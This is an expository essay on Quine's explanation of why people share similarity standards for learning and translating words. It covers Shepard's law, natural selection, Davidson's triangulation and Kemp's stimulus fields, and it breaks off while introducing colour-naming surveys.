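Here d is the distance of the new stimulus from the original, in suitable units, and g is the strength of the response to the new stimulus relative to the response to the original. Each further unit of distance multiplies the response by about 0.37.

Shepard also offered a reason for the curve. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. It can infer that similar berries are bad, but it does not know how similar they must be. If berries vary along one dimension, the bad ones fill a stretch of unknown length s that includes the first berry. If the stretch is equally likely to lie anywhere around that berry, the chance that it also covers a berry at distance x is 1 − x/s when s is greater than x, and zero otherwise. The bird has to average this chance over all the lengths it considers possible. If it gives length s the probability density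 μ²se^(−μs), where μ is a positive constant, the average is exactly e^(−μx). Shepard found that many other assumptions about the length give nearly the same curve.

The argument assumes that bad berries occupy one unbroken region of the bird's space. "Grue" violates this assumption in a space of colours, since its instances fall into a green patch and a blue one. A learner of Shepard's kind avoids grue because of the space it starts with. Goodman was suspicious of such spaces. He argued that laboratory measurements create a scale of similarity for laboratory conditions, and that nobody knows how to check that scale against ordinary judgments. Shepard's law is compatible with much of this, because it relates generalisation to distance, whatever the distances are for a given learner doing a given task.

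The distances depend on weights, and a small calculation shows how much the weights can matter. Two learners have each learned a new word from one red ball. Each calculates the distance from the ball to another object by adding its weight for shape if the shapes differ and its weight for colour if the colours differ, then taking the square root of the total. The first learner gives shape a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1. The second reverses these weights.

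| New object | Shape 4, colour 1 | Shape 1, colour 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball | distance 1, response 0.37 | distance 2, response 0.14 |
| Red kerchief | distance 2, response 0.14 | distance 1, response 0.37 |
| Green kerchief | distance 2.24, response 0.11 | distance 2.24, response 0.11 |

For the first learner the word probably means something like "ball", and for the second something like "red". Taking the square root is one of several ways to combine the differences, and Shepard found that simply adding them suits some pairs of qualities better. If the learners did that, their preferences would be stronger (0.37 against 0.02) but in the same direction.

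Both learners respond fully to another red ball and equally weakly to a green kerchief. A teacher who tested them only on these objects would find perfect agreement, and would need to try a green ball or a red kerchief to discover that they had learned different words.

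## Quine's answer: a harmony produced by natural selection

A linguist and her informant could in principle differ as those two learners do. He might use "Gavagai" for anything of a certain shape while she took it to stand for a colour. Quine's final answer to the puzzle of agreement is that people seldom differ this much about simple observations, because they inherit their similarity standards from common ancestors, whose standards natural selection had fitted to the world. He had most of the parts of this answer by 1980 but did not put them together until 1995, and in the meantime he tried several other approaches.

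### Thirty years of other attempts

In 1960 Quine took it for granted that two people can undergo the same stimulation. Readers of *Word and Object* can easily accept this, because they can take a "stimulation" to be a kind of light, and the same red light can reach two people. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, Publicity, and Pre-Established Harmony*, thinks the book allows this reading but that Quine's later writings on the subject do not. Vilardo (2025), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, examines Davidson's claim that Quine's work contains both a "proximal" position, which puts the stimulus at the nerve endings, and a "distal" one, which puts it out in the world.

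In a 1965 lecture, "Propositional Objects", Quine made clear he meant the nerve endings, and he was already uneasy that translation then seemed to require people's receptors to match. Kemp adds that we ought to be able to translate a porpoise if its squeaks turn out to be language. But Quine had nothing to replace shared stimulation with, and he went on relying on it. In 1975 he discussed the old fantasy that one person might see every colour as its complement. He thought this would make no difference to communication because "the fixed points are just the shared stimulus and the word", although by his own definition there was no shared stimulus.

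Quine came close to his final answer in the Immanuel Kant Lectures at Stanford in 1980. *Quine and the Kantian Problem of Objectivity* (Kemp, 2019) quotes a passage in which he already speaks of a "pre-established harmony" without which nobody could learn words. People learn a word from some public cases and extend it to new ones, where others can check their use. These checks usually confirm the new use, which Quine took as evidence that people's similarity standards agree.

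In these lectures he preferred to call the relation "proximity", a term he took from Shepard, because training can connect things that nobody would call similar. A dog that has learned to salivate at the dinner bell responds to the bell as it does to the smell of meat. But he did not mention Darwin, and he explained the harmony in just the way he had rejected in 1965. If proximity is a matter of nerves, he said, the harmony comes mainly from anatomical similarity, although training in a shared environment also contributes.

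In 1981 Quine tried to avoid comparing different people's receptors by defining an observation sentence for a single speaker. If the speaker assents to the sentence on one occasion, he must also assent on any other occasion that triggers the same total set of his receptors, and the same goes for dissent. Quine then counted a sentence as observational for a community if it was observational for each member. He thought this was enough for the study of scientific evidence, and that the question of how two people share a stimulation could wait for the study of translation, where, he later wrote, "it continued to rankle".

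The definition was also inadequate for scientific evidence. At a conference in St. Louis in 1988, Lars Bergström pointed out that a sentence could be observational for each of several speakers even if they would not assent to it in the same situations. Suppose one chemist always says "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" on smelling rotten eggs, and another always says it on smelling vinegar. By the 1981 definition, the sentence is observational for both, but they could never use it to test a hypothesis together. Quine found it odd that he had overlooked this, because he had made much the same point in 1974 with the example of the angler who feels a nibble.

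### Doing without a shared stimulation

In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine gave up shared stimulation, writing that "we can simply do without it". Davidson had proposed that he move the stimulus outward to the rabbit, but Quine kept it at the nerves and allowed each person's stimulations to be as idiosyncratic as the wiring of the brain. "Rabbit" has a stimulus meaning for the linguist, separate from the one "Gavagai" has for the informant. The linguist translates one by the other only because her exchanges with the informant go smoothly.

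He also repaired the 1981 definition by adding that all members of the group must give the same verdict when they witness the occasion. This excludes the chemists' sentence, but only because Quine has made agreement part of the definition, and it doesn't explain why any sentence meets that requirement.

After this change, Quine could still say that two English sentences have the same stimulus meaning for each English speaker, and therefore for the community. He could no longer say this about an English sentence and a foreign one, except where a whole community is bilingual. In an early review, *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth*, Callaway (1991) noticed that stimulus meaning now had a more limited role in Quine's account of translation than in his account of scientific evidence. Quine conceded that observation sentences had lost some of their special standing as matters of fact. In his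 view, the only "utterly factual" matters were how fluently people converse and how effectively they negotiate when they use a given manual.

Even if people do not share stimulations, somebody still has to judge whether another person is witnessing the right thing. Quine thought we do this by *empathy*, the ability to imagine oneself in another person's position and so judge what that person perceives. In his example, Martha teaches Tom the sentence "It's raining" by encouraging him to say it when she sees that he has noticed the rain, and discouraging him otherwise. So Tom can learn the sentence only if Martha can already judge, in effect, "Tom perceives that it's raining". The linguist makes the same kind of judgment when she looks from her informant to the rabbit.

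Empathy lets people tell what others perceive without considering their nerves. Tom might notice rain by seeing drops on a window or hearing them on the roof, and a different set of receptors fires each time. Quine was sure that some neural trait unites all these events in Tom, because Tom learned to use one sentence for them all. But he thought it hopeless to look for a neurological description that covers everybody's perceptions of rain. Martha doesn't need one to tell that Tom perceives rain, since she can look at his face and at the weather. Quine compared this ability to recognising a face that one could not draw or describe.

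All this seems true of how people teach and translate, but it does not solve the puzzle. Kemp notes that Quine did not present empathy as a solution and did not return to it when he discussed the problem later. In his 2017 paper Kemp gives two reasons why it would not work as one. How people acquire a language is a separate matter from what they possess once they have acquired it, and the nervous mechanism behind a perception differs from person to person anyway. A more direct reason is that empathy depends on people's standards matching, so it cannot explain why they match. When Martha asks herself what she would notice from where Tom is standing, her answer is right about Tom only if he sorts scenes much as she does. If Tom grouped rain with every grey sky, she would encourage him at the wrong moments without realising it.

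### The exchange with Gary Ebbs

Gary Ebbs published a review of *Pursuit of Truth* in 1994. Quine came across it a year late and wrote two replies, which were first published in *Quine and his place in history* (Janssen-Lauret and Kemp, 2016). In *Preestablished Harmony (1995)*, Quine (2016) called the review brilliant and said he was thankful that Ebbs had missed "one vital point", because if so careful a reader had missed it, others would have too, and Quine now knew that he had to explain it better. He began the other reply, *Response to Gary Ebbs (1995)*, in nearly the same words.

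Quine answered that people's similarity standards are in harmony with each other, and that this harmony is "rooted in natural selection". Ebbs could hardly have found this in the book, because in the opening section Quine had written only that evolutionary genetics accounts for the standards of similarity behind people's generalisations. That might explain why one person generalises successfully, but not why two people generalise alike. Quine had used natural selection for the same limited purpose in 1969, in the passage from *Natural Kinds* that *Evolution Quotes* reproduces. In 1980 he had mentioned a harmony between people but explained it by anatomy, and in 1995 he explained it by natural selection.

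Quine also showed in his reply to Ebbs that the puzzle arises within a single language. A mother gets her child to say "Milk" once, in an appropriate situation, and the child's use of the word continues to agree with hers. Quine could no longer explain this by saying that she and the child associate the word with the same stimulations. Social training cannot fully explain it either, since the child has to extend the word from the rewarded cases to new ones. If one child extended it to every white thing, and the next to everything in a cup, she would have to correct each of them almost without end. In practice a few corrections are enough. So harmony of standards is needed to explain how training works, as well as how a linguist can manage with so little of it.

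### The harmony condition

In *From Stimulus to Science*, Quine approached the problem through animal calls. Apes have one call for a leopard or lion, another for an eagle and perhaps another for fruit trees. Each ape tends to give a call when it undergoes any of a range of stimulations that are similar by its own standard, and the others react appropriately when they hear it. But the stimulations and the standards are private to each ape, so it is not obvious how the troop coordinates.

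Quine answered that coordination requires a "public harmony of private standards" of perceptual similarity. If two people witness one scene together and later witness another, and the two scenes are perceptually similar for one of them by his standards, they will usually be similar for the other by hers. Because perceptual similarity is a relation between three stimulations, we can state the condition more exactly with three scenes. If scene C is closer to A than to B for one witness, it will usually be closer to A than to B for the other.

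We can apply this to "Gavagai" with some invented numbers. Let the scenes be a rabbit today, another rabbit tomorrow and an empty lawn. Each person's similarity space contains distances between the stimulations that these scenes produce in that person:

| | Today's rabbit to tomorrow's rabbit | Today's rabbit to the empty lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 2 | 9 |
| Translator | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the native says "Gavagai" at today's rabbit, the translator has a stimulation of her own. Tomorrow's rabbit gives her another, which is close to the first by her standard (0.3 against 0.8), so she says "Gavagai". The native's own stimulations from the two rabbits are also close by his standard (2 against 9), so he agrees. At the empty lawn, both would say no.

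The condition requires only that the order of distances in the native's row match the order in the translator's, so nobody compares his nerve states with hers. Asking whether his 2 is larger than her 0.3 would be pointless, because the distances belong to different spaces and need not have a common unit. The orders could match even if he had twice as many receptors as she has, in a quite different arrangement.

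The exchange also depends on similarity between sounds. The native has to hear the translator's "Gavagai", in her foreign accent, as the word he used the day before. In *Natural Kinds* Quine had already pointed out that learning a word depends on resemblance both between present and past circumstances and between present and past utterances. He later extended the harmony to speech sounds, saying that people tend to group utterances of "Rain" together as they do rainy scenes.

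The name "preestablished harmony" comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who held that mind and body never act on each other but correspond because God made them that way, like two well-built clocks that show the same time. Quine kept the idea of "harmony without interaction" but removed God from the explanation. The native's nerves do not act on the translator's, and neither person needs to have adjusted to the other before they meet.

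Quine (2000), in *I, You, and It*, describes the same situation as a triangle with an object and two observers at its corners. The object reflects light to both observers, in somewhat different patterns because they stand in different places, and the light sets off a different series of nerve events in each. According to Kemp's account of the essay, we have evidence that two people share standards if events that produce similar nerve events in one also produce similar nerve events in the other, and this keeps happening with other events.

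An experimenter could therefore test for harmony by training two people separately with rewards and penalties, as the trainer did with the dog, and then seeing whether they group new scenes alike. The claim that such harmony exists is empirical, and it can be true even if Quine was wrong about the cause. It is a claim about what usually happens, so a man who cannot tell red from green does not refute it by grouping some things differently from his neighbours.

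Quine did not have to change his definition of an observation sentence again. According to Kemp, the harmony explains why there are sentences on which all witnesses agree, and so shows that the definition of the early 1990s was already adequate.

### The argument from natural selection

Quine gave his fullest short statement of the cause in "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), the essay in which he also stated the puzzle most sharply. He explained the harmony between people by a "yet deeper, but more faltering" harmony between people's standards and their environment. We can set out the argument, which Kemp quotes at length, in steps:

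1. People tend to expect perceptually similar stimulations to have similar sequels.
2. Successful expectations have always helped creatures to survive, for instance by helping them to evade predators and catch prey.
3. Natural selection has therefore favoured innate similarity standards that fit the environment, so that stimulations which seem alike do tend to have similar sequels.
4. Human beings share an ancestral gene pool, so they have inherited much the same innate standards.
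5. Their standards therefore harmonise with each other.

Quine called the tendency in step 1 an inductive instinct. Like a child's first similarity standard, it has to be in place before any learning starts.

Suppose one of our ancestors groups a leopard at noon with a leopard at dusk, while another groups the leopard at dusk with everything else she sees at dusk. Both have narrowly escaped a leopard at noon. When a leopard appears at dusk, the first expects danger and runs, while the second expects no danger. Both have the inductive instinct, but their similarity standards differ, so natural selection can act on the difference. This assumes that standards vary among individuals and that children inherit them.

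The same example shows why natural selection can produce harmony between people whose nerves differ. Leopards kill people who fail to run, whichever receptors fired, and two people with different retinas who both run are equally likely to survive. Natural selection therefore favours similar responses and is largely unaffected by the anatomical differences that had troubled Quine since 1965. In a note that Hubálek (2025) uses as an epigraph, Quine wrote that natural selection "dissolves disparateness of neural input into a like output".

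The argument supports only an approximate fit between our similarity standards and the environment. A death cap looks much like some edible mushrooms, and someone who eats it because of that resemblance may die. Natural selection only had to favour people whose standards led to fewer such mistakes than their rivals' did. This is presumably why Quine called the harmony with the environment faltering.

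The argument is also very general. Quine did not cite measurements of how similar people's standards are or name genes that affect them, and critics dispute how much natural selection can explain here. Steps 1 and 2 seem hard to deny. The argument relies mainly on step 4 to extend its conclusion from one person to others, but that step leaves open which standards are innate and how much they vary among people who share a gene pool.

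### Environment, ancestry and correction

Quine names common environment and common ancestry together in *From Stimulus to Science*. In "Progress on Two Fronts" he gives them separate roles, using the environment to explain why similarity standards work and the shared gene pool to explain why people have the same ones.

A common environment should by itself produce some harmony between unrelated species, at least where mistakes are dangerous. Two species that live in the same forest and fear the same leopards would both do better if they grouped leopards together. But many standards can fit the same environment equally well. Suppose that one species recognises rabbits by their long ears and the other by their white tails. If every rabbit in the forest has both, the two species will agree on every rabbit and be equally good at catching them. They will disagree about a dummy with long ears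 and no tail, but natural selection would not have removed this difference, because it never affected how well they caught rabbits.

Common ancestry would remove it, because members of one species would tend to inherit the same cue. Ancestry also explains why people agree when their standards fit the environment badly. Nearly everybody finds a death cap similar to certain edible mushrooms, although eating them has very different results. An inherited way of seeing can explain this agreement, but a fit with the environment cannot, since the resemblance is misleading. Ancestry alone cannot explain why people's expectations so often come true, however, because people can inherit a useless standard as faithfully as a useful one.

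The argument is strongest for creatures that share both ancestry and selective pressures. A linguist and her informant may have grown up on different continents, but they belong to one species, and their ancestors lived under the same pressures for most of human history. The argument is weaker for a porpoise, whose ancestors diverged from ours long ago and have lived in the sea, and an artificial system shares no biological ancestry with us.

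Kemp adds that people gain directly when their standards fit nature and also indirectly when they share standards with each other, especially because this makes language possible. On his account, people whose standards differed from their fellows' tended to have fewer children. This goes beyond the passage he quotes from "Progress on Two Fronts", in which agreement between people follows "derivatively" from their shared genes. If agreement is only a by-product, natural selection does not favour everybody using the same cue. But if agreement is itself an advantage, an individual who uses the tail among neighbours who use the ears is at a disadvantage, because he will sometimes misunderstand their calls.

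Quine also named a third factor, which operates during an individual's life. Animals hear each other's calls and people hear each other's words, which tends to cancel out random deviations between them. For example, a young ape that gives the eagle call at a harmless bird hears no eagle call from the others, and in time it learns to reserve the call for eagles. Quine credited Wittgenstein with a similar observation about a person who names her own sensations alone. She might give each new sensation the same name because it resembles the last one, and gradually end up using the name for something very different. When people name things in public, others notice the drift and stop it.

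This sort of correction requires some existing harmony. The young ape has to hear the others' eagle calls as similar to each other, and the others have to give those calls in response to much the same birds. The deviations must also be small and unsystematic, because if every ape sorted birds in its own way, the troop would have no common usage to correct anyone towards.

Correction also cannot explain the linguist's early success. She and her informant had never heard each other speak before they met, and each had spent a lifetime adjusting to a different community. When he agrees with her about the next rabbit, they can only be relying on what they already had in common. Once they are talking, he can begin to correct her as her parents once did, and she can learn about the local fly he watches for above the grass.

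## Objections to the argument and rival explanations

Quine holds that a linguist and her informant are each born with a similarity standard, and that the two standards match because of natural selection. Few of his critics deny that people are born with such a standard. Even in his dispute with Noam Chomsky, who called the indeterminacy of translation trivial, Quine wrote that the behaviourist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus", as *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts. Critics do dispute whether natural selection explains the match, and some think Quine had to explain it only because he located the stimulus in people's nerves.

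### Selection or common descent

Natural selection could act only on differences that affected how well our ancestors survived and reproduced. Suppose animals differ only in whether they have long ears, have a white tail, and hop, which makes eight possible kinds. Suppose also that our ancestors met only two of these kinds, rabbits with all three features and other animals with none. A rule for picking out rabbits has to give the right answer for those two kinds but can give either answer for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would have served our ancestors equally well. Two people with rules drawn at random from the 64 would always agree about the two kinds our ancestors met, but they would agree only half the time about a hopping animal with short ears and no white tail.

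People probably do better than that on unfamiliar cases such as dummy rabbits. Common descent would explain this, since one of the 64 rules may have spread through an ancestral population, for a good reason or for none, and everyone alive may have inherited it.

Quine's appeal to successful expectations seems less essential to explaining the harmony of similarity standards than he suggests. If an ancestral population had acquired its standards by chance alone, its descendants would still share them. Natural selection does help to keep the standards shared, because people whose inherited standards led them to badly misjudge dangers such as leopards would have left few children.

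Natural selection would not have removed people who sorted dummies oddly, since they would have left as many children as anybody else. Inherited traits vary, and variation that makes no difference to survival can persist indefinitely. We should therefore expect nearly everyone to agree about leopards, but agreement about things that never mattered to survival depends on how much inherited variation there is, and Quine's argument includes no estimate of that.

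Common descent also fits awkwardly with the way Quine set up the puzzle. He had ruled out anatomical likeness as an explanation, yet people can inherit a similarity standard only by inheriting a way of building a nervous system. Kemp reports that Quine was confident scientists could in principle explain the harmony in terms of nerves and genes, though the task would be immense. People's nervous systems must then be alike in some respect, even if not in the arrangement of their receptors. Kemp compares the harmony to other traits people share despite their anatomical differences, such as walking, liking sugar and flinching at loud noises. Quine therefore still relied on anatomical likeness, but at a coarser level, and he could not say what that likeness consists in.

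Another objection is that Quine's argument concerns the standards people are born with, but the linguist and her informant are adults, and Quine thought that a person's sense of similarity changes with age. Two people might start with similar standards and end up with different ones. To reach a conclusion about adults, Quine also needs to assume that experience changes people's standards only a little, or changes them all in the same direction. This is plausible for rabbits and rain, which are much the same everywhere, but less plausible for things that people in one place handle every day and people in another never see.

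### Whether the standards must track truth

Quine wanted natural selection to explain more than agreement. According to Gubelmann's *From shared stimuli to preestablished harmony* (2019), he first used it to secure a "degree of objective validity" for scientific concepts, and only from 1995 to explain how people can communicate. Inborn similarity standards must match the world in some respect to support the validity of science, but it is much less clear that they must do so to produce agreement.

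Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection produces minds that find out truths. Alvin Plantinga argues that it favours behaviour that keeps a creature alive, whatever the creature believes. In one of his examples, Paul would like to be eaten by a tiger, but he runs away from every tiger he meets because he always thinks that this one is unlikely to eat him and goes to look for a better prospect. Plantinga concludes that people who think unguided evolution produced their minds have little reason to trust those minds, or to trust that very opinion. Hilary Kornblith thinks, on the contrary, that natural selection has favoured capacities that tend to produce true beliefs, and that the reasoning which keeps animals alive is continuous with the reasoning behind successful science. Tyler Burge and Penelope Maddy think that we can't tell whether an ability delivers truths from the fact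 that natural selection produced it.

Quine's explanation of agreement can survive whichever of them is right. Paul's beliefs about tigers are absurd, but he groups tigers together just as other people do, and he would assent to "Tiger?" on the same occasions. Plantinga could reply that Quine's explanation relies on evolutionary theory, which is itself a product of the minds whose reliability is in question. But this would be a reason to doubt every scientific claim, and Quine would not have accepted a demand to defend them all at once, because he thought that philosophy has no standpoint outside science.

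People can also agree by making the same mistake. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, although it takes up no more of the sky. A linguist who hears a remark under a rising moon might translate it as "The moon is big", repeat the remark the next evening, and find that her informant agrees. An inherited quirk of vision would explain this agreement.

Natural selection can even favour a mistake. Suppose that one rustle in a hundred comes from a leopard, and that a creature loses 1 unit by running from a rustle and 1,000 by staying put when there is a leopard. A creature that always runs loses 1 per rustle, and one that never runs loses 10 on average. The one that runs does better, although 99 times in a hundred there is no leopard. Survival depends on how harmful errors are as well as how frequent, so Quine's premise that successful expectation has survival value is only roughly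 right. Quine's test for similarity considers only how a creature responds, so by that test the creature that runs treats harmless rustles as more like leopards than like silence, even if it is only being careful and does not really expect a leopard. Its descendants would tend to do the same, and so would agree with each other.

Accuracy still matters for agreement between species that are not closely related. They have no particular reason to make the same mistake, but they will agree wherever both are right. So if a porpoise sorted things as we do, that would be better evidence that the sorting fits the world than agreement between two humans, who may have inherited the same error.

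Quine's own view of realism is hard to pin down. In one note he called natural selection "the great solvent", which "dissolves realism and idealism into each other", and wrote that similarity is "projected on the world from our associations". Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, starts from this note and reads Quine as closer to anti-realism than to realism. On his reading, we can know that there is a world independent of us, but not whether it comes divided into kinds. Organisms can cope with their environment without copying its structure. He quotes Louis Menand's account of the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of ideas as tools that, like a hand, matter for whether they work rather than for how they correspond to the world.

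If Hubálek is right, people can agree without there being one correct way of sorting things, and Quine could explain their agreement in the same way even if nature had no divisions of its own. But it becomes harder to understand why people's standards also fit their environment. Quine held that they fit because stimulations that seem alike tend to have similar sequels. If we project similarity onto the sequels too, almost any standard might count as successful when judged by that same standard. Presumably death prevents this, because a creature that failed to group two leopards together would still get eaten, even if the leopards are alike only by our standards. The note gives Hubálek only partial support, because in it Quine also wrote that "relative similarity is what is objective".

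### The evidence that Quine left out

Gubelmann developed his criticism of Quine's use of natural selection in a book, also published in 2019. He describes it as an internal critique, meaning that he holds Quine to commitments Quine himself accepted. One of these is that philosophy is part of science. On that view, a philosopher who explains something by natural selection is making a biological claim and needs the kind of evidence a biologist would need.

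Philosophers of biology have tried to spell out what that evidence is. Gubelmann cites two of them, Robert Brandon and Robert Richardson. In *Adaptation and Environment* (1990), Brandon listed five things that a complete explanation of a trait as an adaptation would include, and Richardson later used the list against evolutionary psychology, the attempt to explain features of the human mind by the problems our ancestors faced. Measured against Brandon's list, Quine's argument is only a sketch:

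| What a complete explanation includes | What Quine offered |
|---|---|
| Evidence that some variants did better than others in the relevant environment | An assumption that they did |
| An ecological reason why they did better | Evading predators and catching prey |
| Evidence that the trait is heritable | An assumption that it is |
| The structure of the population, including gene flow between groups and differences in selection | "An ancestral gene pool" |
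| Which form of the trait came first and what evolved from it | A comparison with ape calls |

The weakness about populations matters most for the claim that people's similarity standards are in harmony. If groups of our ancestors lived apart for long enough, in places where different mistakes were dangerous, their standards could have diverged even though they all descend from one gene pool. Whether this happened is a question for measurement.

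None of this makes it doubtful that people's standards match. Kemp regards the harmony as "undoubtedly real", citing the way infants track moving objects. Quine's account of its cause, however, remains a conjecture. Gubelmann draws a wider and more severe conclusion after examining results from behaviourism and from developmental and perceptual psychology. He argues that naturalists in Quine's tradition are committed to scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, but cannot defend it. That conclusion threatens the validity Quine claimed for science much more than it threatens his explanation of agreement.

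Gubelmann also criticises Quine's account of how a child learns from the pleasure it takes in its mother's approval. Approving, like believing, is an attitude toward something under a description. Somebody can approve of a right to asylum for all citizens of countries at war even if no country is at war. Quine hoped to describe a child's training without words for such attitudes, and Gubelmann suggests that he never quite managed it. Hans-Johann Glock had raised a similar worry about radical translation in 2003. An informant who is asked "Gavagai?" can give a useful answer only if he understands that the linguist is asking him something, and that the point of the conversation is to teach her his language. Matching similarity standards would not give him that understanding, so it seems that the two must also share some grasp of what questions, teaching and approval are.

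### Putting the stimulus at the rabbit

Quine had trouble explaining how two people can share a stimulation because he located it at the nerve endings. Davidson proposed avoiding this problem by taking the stimulus to be the object they see, such as a rabbit. Two people then share a stimulus when they both see the same rabbit.

To defend this choice, Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, considered a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. The dog would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the right way, or made the right nerves fire. It might even seem better to call the firing of the nerve endings the stimulus, since more can go wrong between the bell and the dog. According to Davidson, we pick out the bell because we group the ringings of bells together. We cannot easily observe the vibrations, and we would struggle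 to say what makes them similar without mentioning bells.

A child learning to say "table" finds tables similar, we find tables similar, and we find the child's utterances of "table" similar. Davidson imagined one line running from the child towards whatever it is responding to, and another running from us. The lines meet at the table, the common cause of the child's response and ours. A third line, between us and the child, completes a triangle, and Davidson called this *triangulation*. He thought that without a second creature there would be no answer to whether the child is responding to something across the room or to something on its own skin. He concluded that nobody could have a first language that only they understood.

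Two people with matching similarity standards will say yes and no on the same occasions. But this doesn't determine whether they are talking about rabbits, about a certain pattern of light, or about events in their own eyes, because these ordinarily occur together. On Davidson's triangulation account, they are talking about rabbits, because only the rabbit is a common cause of both people's responses.

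Kemp reports two reasons why Quine rejected Davidson's proposal. First, Quine wanted to explain how people get from the firing of their nerves to talk about rabbits, and eventually to science. Anyone who begins with the rabbit as a shared stimulus assumes that people have already overcome the differences between their nerves, which Kemp, borrowing a remark from Bertrand Russell, likens to preferring theft to honest toil. Second, many observation sentences have no object to put at the corner of the triangle. When two people agree that it's dark, there is no object they are both responding to. Davidson could use the situation of its being dark instead, but Quine thought situations were vague and no better than facts or propositions, which he rejected because philosophers had no satisfactory way to say when two of them are the same.

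These reasons don't refute Davidson. As Kemp notes, someone can use the idea of a shared object in an account of meaning and leave others to explain how people come to refer to objects. But that explanation is the one Quine was looking for, and Davidson more or less concedes that he needs it. For the teaching of "table" to work, he wrote, the innate similarity responses of child and teacher "must be much alike", because a child who grouped things differently would seem to the teacher to respond inconsistently to similar things. In a footnote he added that all that matters for his purposes is that people generalise in one way rather than another, and that they do so in similar ways.

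The triangle therefore presupposes the harmony of similarity standards. Suppose that a child groups tables with everything else that is brown, so that the child responds to brown things while the teacher responds to tables. In a room with one brown table, they may seem to respond to the same thing, but their responses will differ when a brown dog walks in or the family buys a white table. Davidson said little about why such mismatches are rare, beyond remarking that creatures could learn nothing if their genes gave them no ability to discriminate. Quine can thus explain why people respond to the same things, and Davidson can explain what follows about the content of their words once they do. By 2000 Quine himself was drawing a triangle with an object at one corner, although he still located each person's stimulation in the nerves.

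Davidson required less than Quine in one respect, because he thought that two people can communicate without speaking alike. Someone who spoke only Sherpa and someone who spoke only English could learn to interpret each other, even if their vocal cords could not make the same sounds. They would need to group the same things together, and each would have to hear the other's remarks as similar from one occasion to the next.

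Quine's appeal to natural selection might provide another way to locate the stimulus. Leopards, not patterns of light, killed our ancestors, so one could say that a fear of leopards is about leopards even if only one creature has it. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have built theories of meaning on this idea, and these theories allow a lone creature's responses to be about something. One difficulty for them is determining exactly what a response is about. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark pellets, and philosophers have long argued over whether its ancestors' success makes the snapping about flies, food, or small dark moving things.

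### Putting the stimulus at the skin

Kemp places the stimulus between Quine's position and Davidson's. He suggests going back to the pattern of light that Quine described in 1960, before Quine settled on the firing of nerves. His *stimulus field* consists of the physical forces and chemicals in a layer about a centimetre thick immediately outside a person's body. The same light can reach two people's eyes, even though no two people have the same receptors.

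Kemp describes how an experimenter might map such a field for one person. Each data point consists of a sentence, a place on the body, a force or substance present there, and a verdict. For smell, the experimenter samples the air just below the nostrils while asking "Rotten eggs?". If the air contains hydrogen sulphide and the person says yes, she records the sentence, the nose, hydrogen sulphide and "affirmative". For sound, she puts a microphone at each ear, and would presumably record a no to "Barking?" when the sound is a pure 440-hertz tone. For sight, she mounts a small camera between the eyes, with a field of view 180 degrees wide and 120 degrees high.

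Touch causes more trouble. The same water can feel warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, so Kemp suggests asking whether one temperature feels warmer than another applied to the same place on the body a moment later. Because bodies also differ in size, he proposes first comparing people of similar build, then matching the same body parts across the groups, such as left cheek to left cheek.

The experimenter repeats the procedure with many people and keeps only the data that hold for, say, at least 95 per cent of them. These data make up the stimulus field of the sentence for the whole community. Two people can literally share this field, whereas on Quine's account, Kemp writes, their agreement might seem only apparent once we look at their nerves. If the linguist could reproduce the pattern of light that gets a yes to "Gavagai?", she could also put on a headset and see the rabbit for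 herself, but she would learn nothing about rabbits from a list of the nerve endings that fired in her informant.

Kemp has since extended the idea to scientific evidence. Quine thought that theories are tested through *observation categoricals*, which join two observation sentences into a generalisation such as "Whenever it's snowing, it's cold". If the meaning of each part depends on one person's receptors, the evidence for a theory is, strictly speaking, different for every scientist. Replacing stimulus meanings with stimulus fields makes the evidence the same for all of them. Kemp also wants to count records of particular occasions as evidence, such as a report that it was raining and cloudy at a certain place and time. Witnesses and those who hear from them can pass on such reports, which means a student who has handled few chemicals can still possess the evidence for chemistry. This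 is an advantage over Quine's account, in which each person seems to have to build up a science from his own observations.

Kemp says what people's agreement consists in, but he doesn't explain, or claim to explain, why they agree. He acknowledges that nothing guarantees in advance that even one pattern of light will get the same verdict from different people. If none did, the 95 per cent rule would leave the experimenter with no patterns, and the community would have no observation sentences. Kemp still thinks the harmony of people's similarity standards explains why this doesn't happen, but he leaves that harmony to the evolutionary study of the nervous system and thinks the theory of translation can proceed without it.

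Translation probably cannot do without shared similarity standards entirely. A linguist who has seen one rabbit has to guess what her informant will say about the next. The records contain only tested cases, and physical measurement alone does not determine how to extend them, since the light from two rabbits in different places may have less in common than the light from a lawn with and without a distant rabbit. She has to judge which new patterns resemble the old ones, and her judgment is a good guide to his only if their standards match.

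Kemp gives the example of aliens that sense only magnetism, which humans cannot feel. On Quine's account, a linguist could learn which receptors fire in one alien but could identify nothing that the aliens share as a group. On Kemp's, she could measure the magnetic field around many of them, find the fluctuations that go with assent to a given sentence, and then work out which nearby events cause those fluctuations. She would have to work slowly, sentence by sentence, whereas with a human informant she could make a good guess after a single rabbit appeared. Kemp does not promise that she would succeed with the aliens.

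## How far human beings do share similarity standards

Quine inferred that people's similarity standards agree from how easily children pick up words and linguists get started on unknown languages, but he never measured the agreement. Other researchers have measured it, mostly to settle a different dispute, over whether languages label categories that everybody already has or teach those categories to their speakers.

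Two people can rank things by similarity in the same way and still sort them into different categories. Both may find orange more like red than like blue, while only one of them calls orange things "red". Quine's harmony condition requires only the shared ranking. Most of the measurements are of category boundaries, so they bear on his claim less directly than they seem to.

### Colour names in unwritten languages

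Colour is the best-studied case, partly because an investigator can take the same set of painted chips to any village. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same 11 categories. They had data on 20 languages, but 17 were written languages of industrialised societies. They tested the speakers around San Francisco, usually one per language, and all of them knew English.

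The World Color Survey was a response to these weaknesses. Its fieldworkers studied 110 unwritten languages, including Abidji in Ivory Coast and Zapotec in Mexico. For each language, they had about 24 speakers, monolingual where possible, name 330 color chips one at a time.

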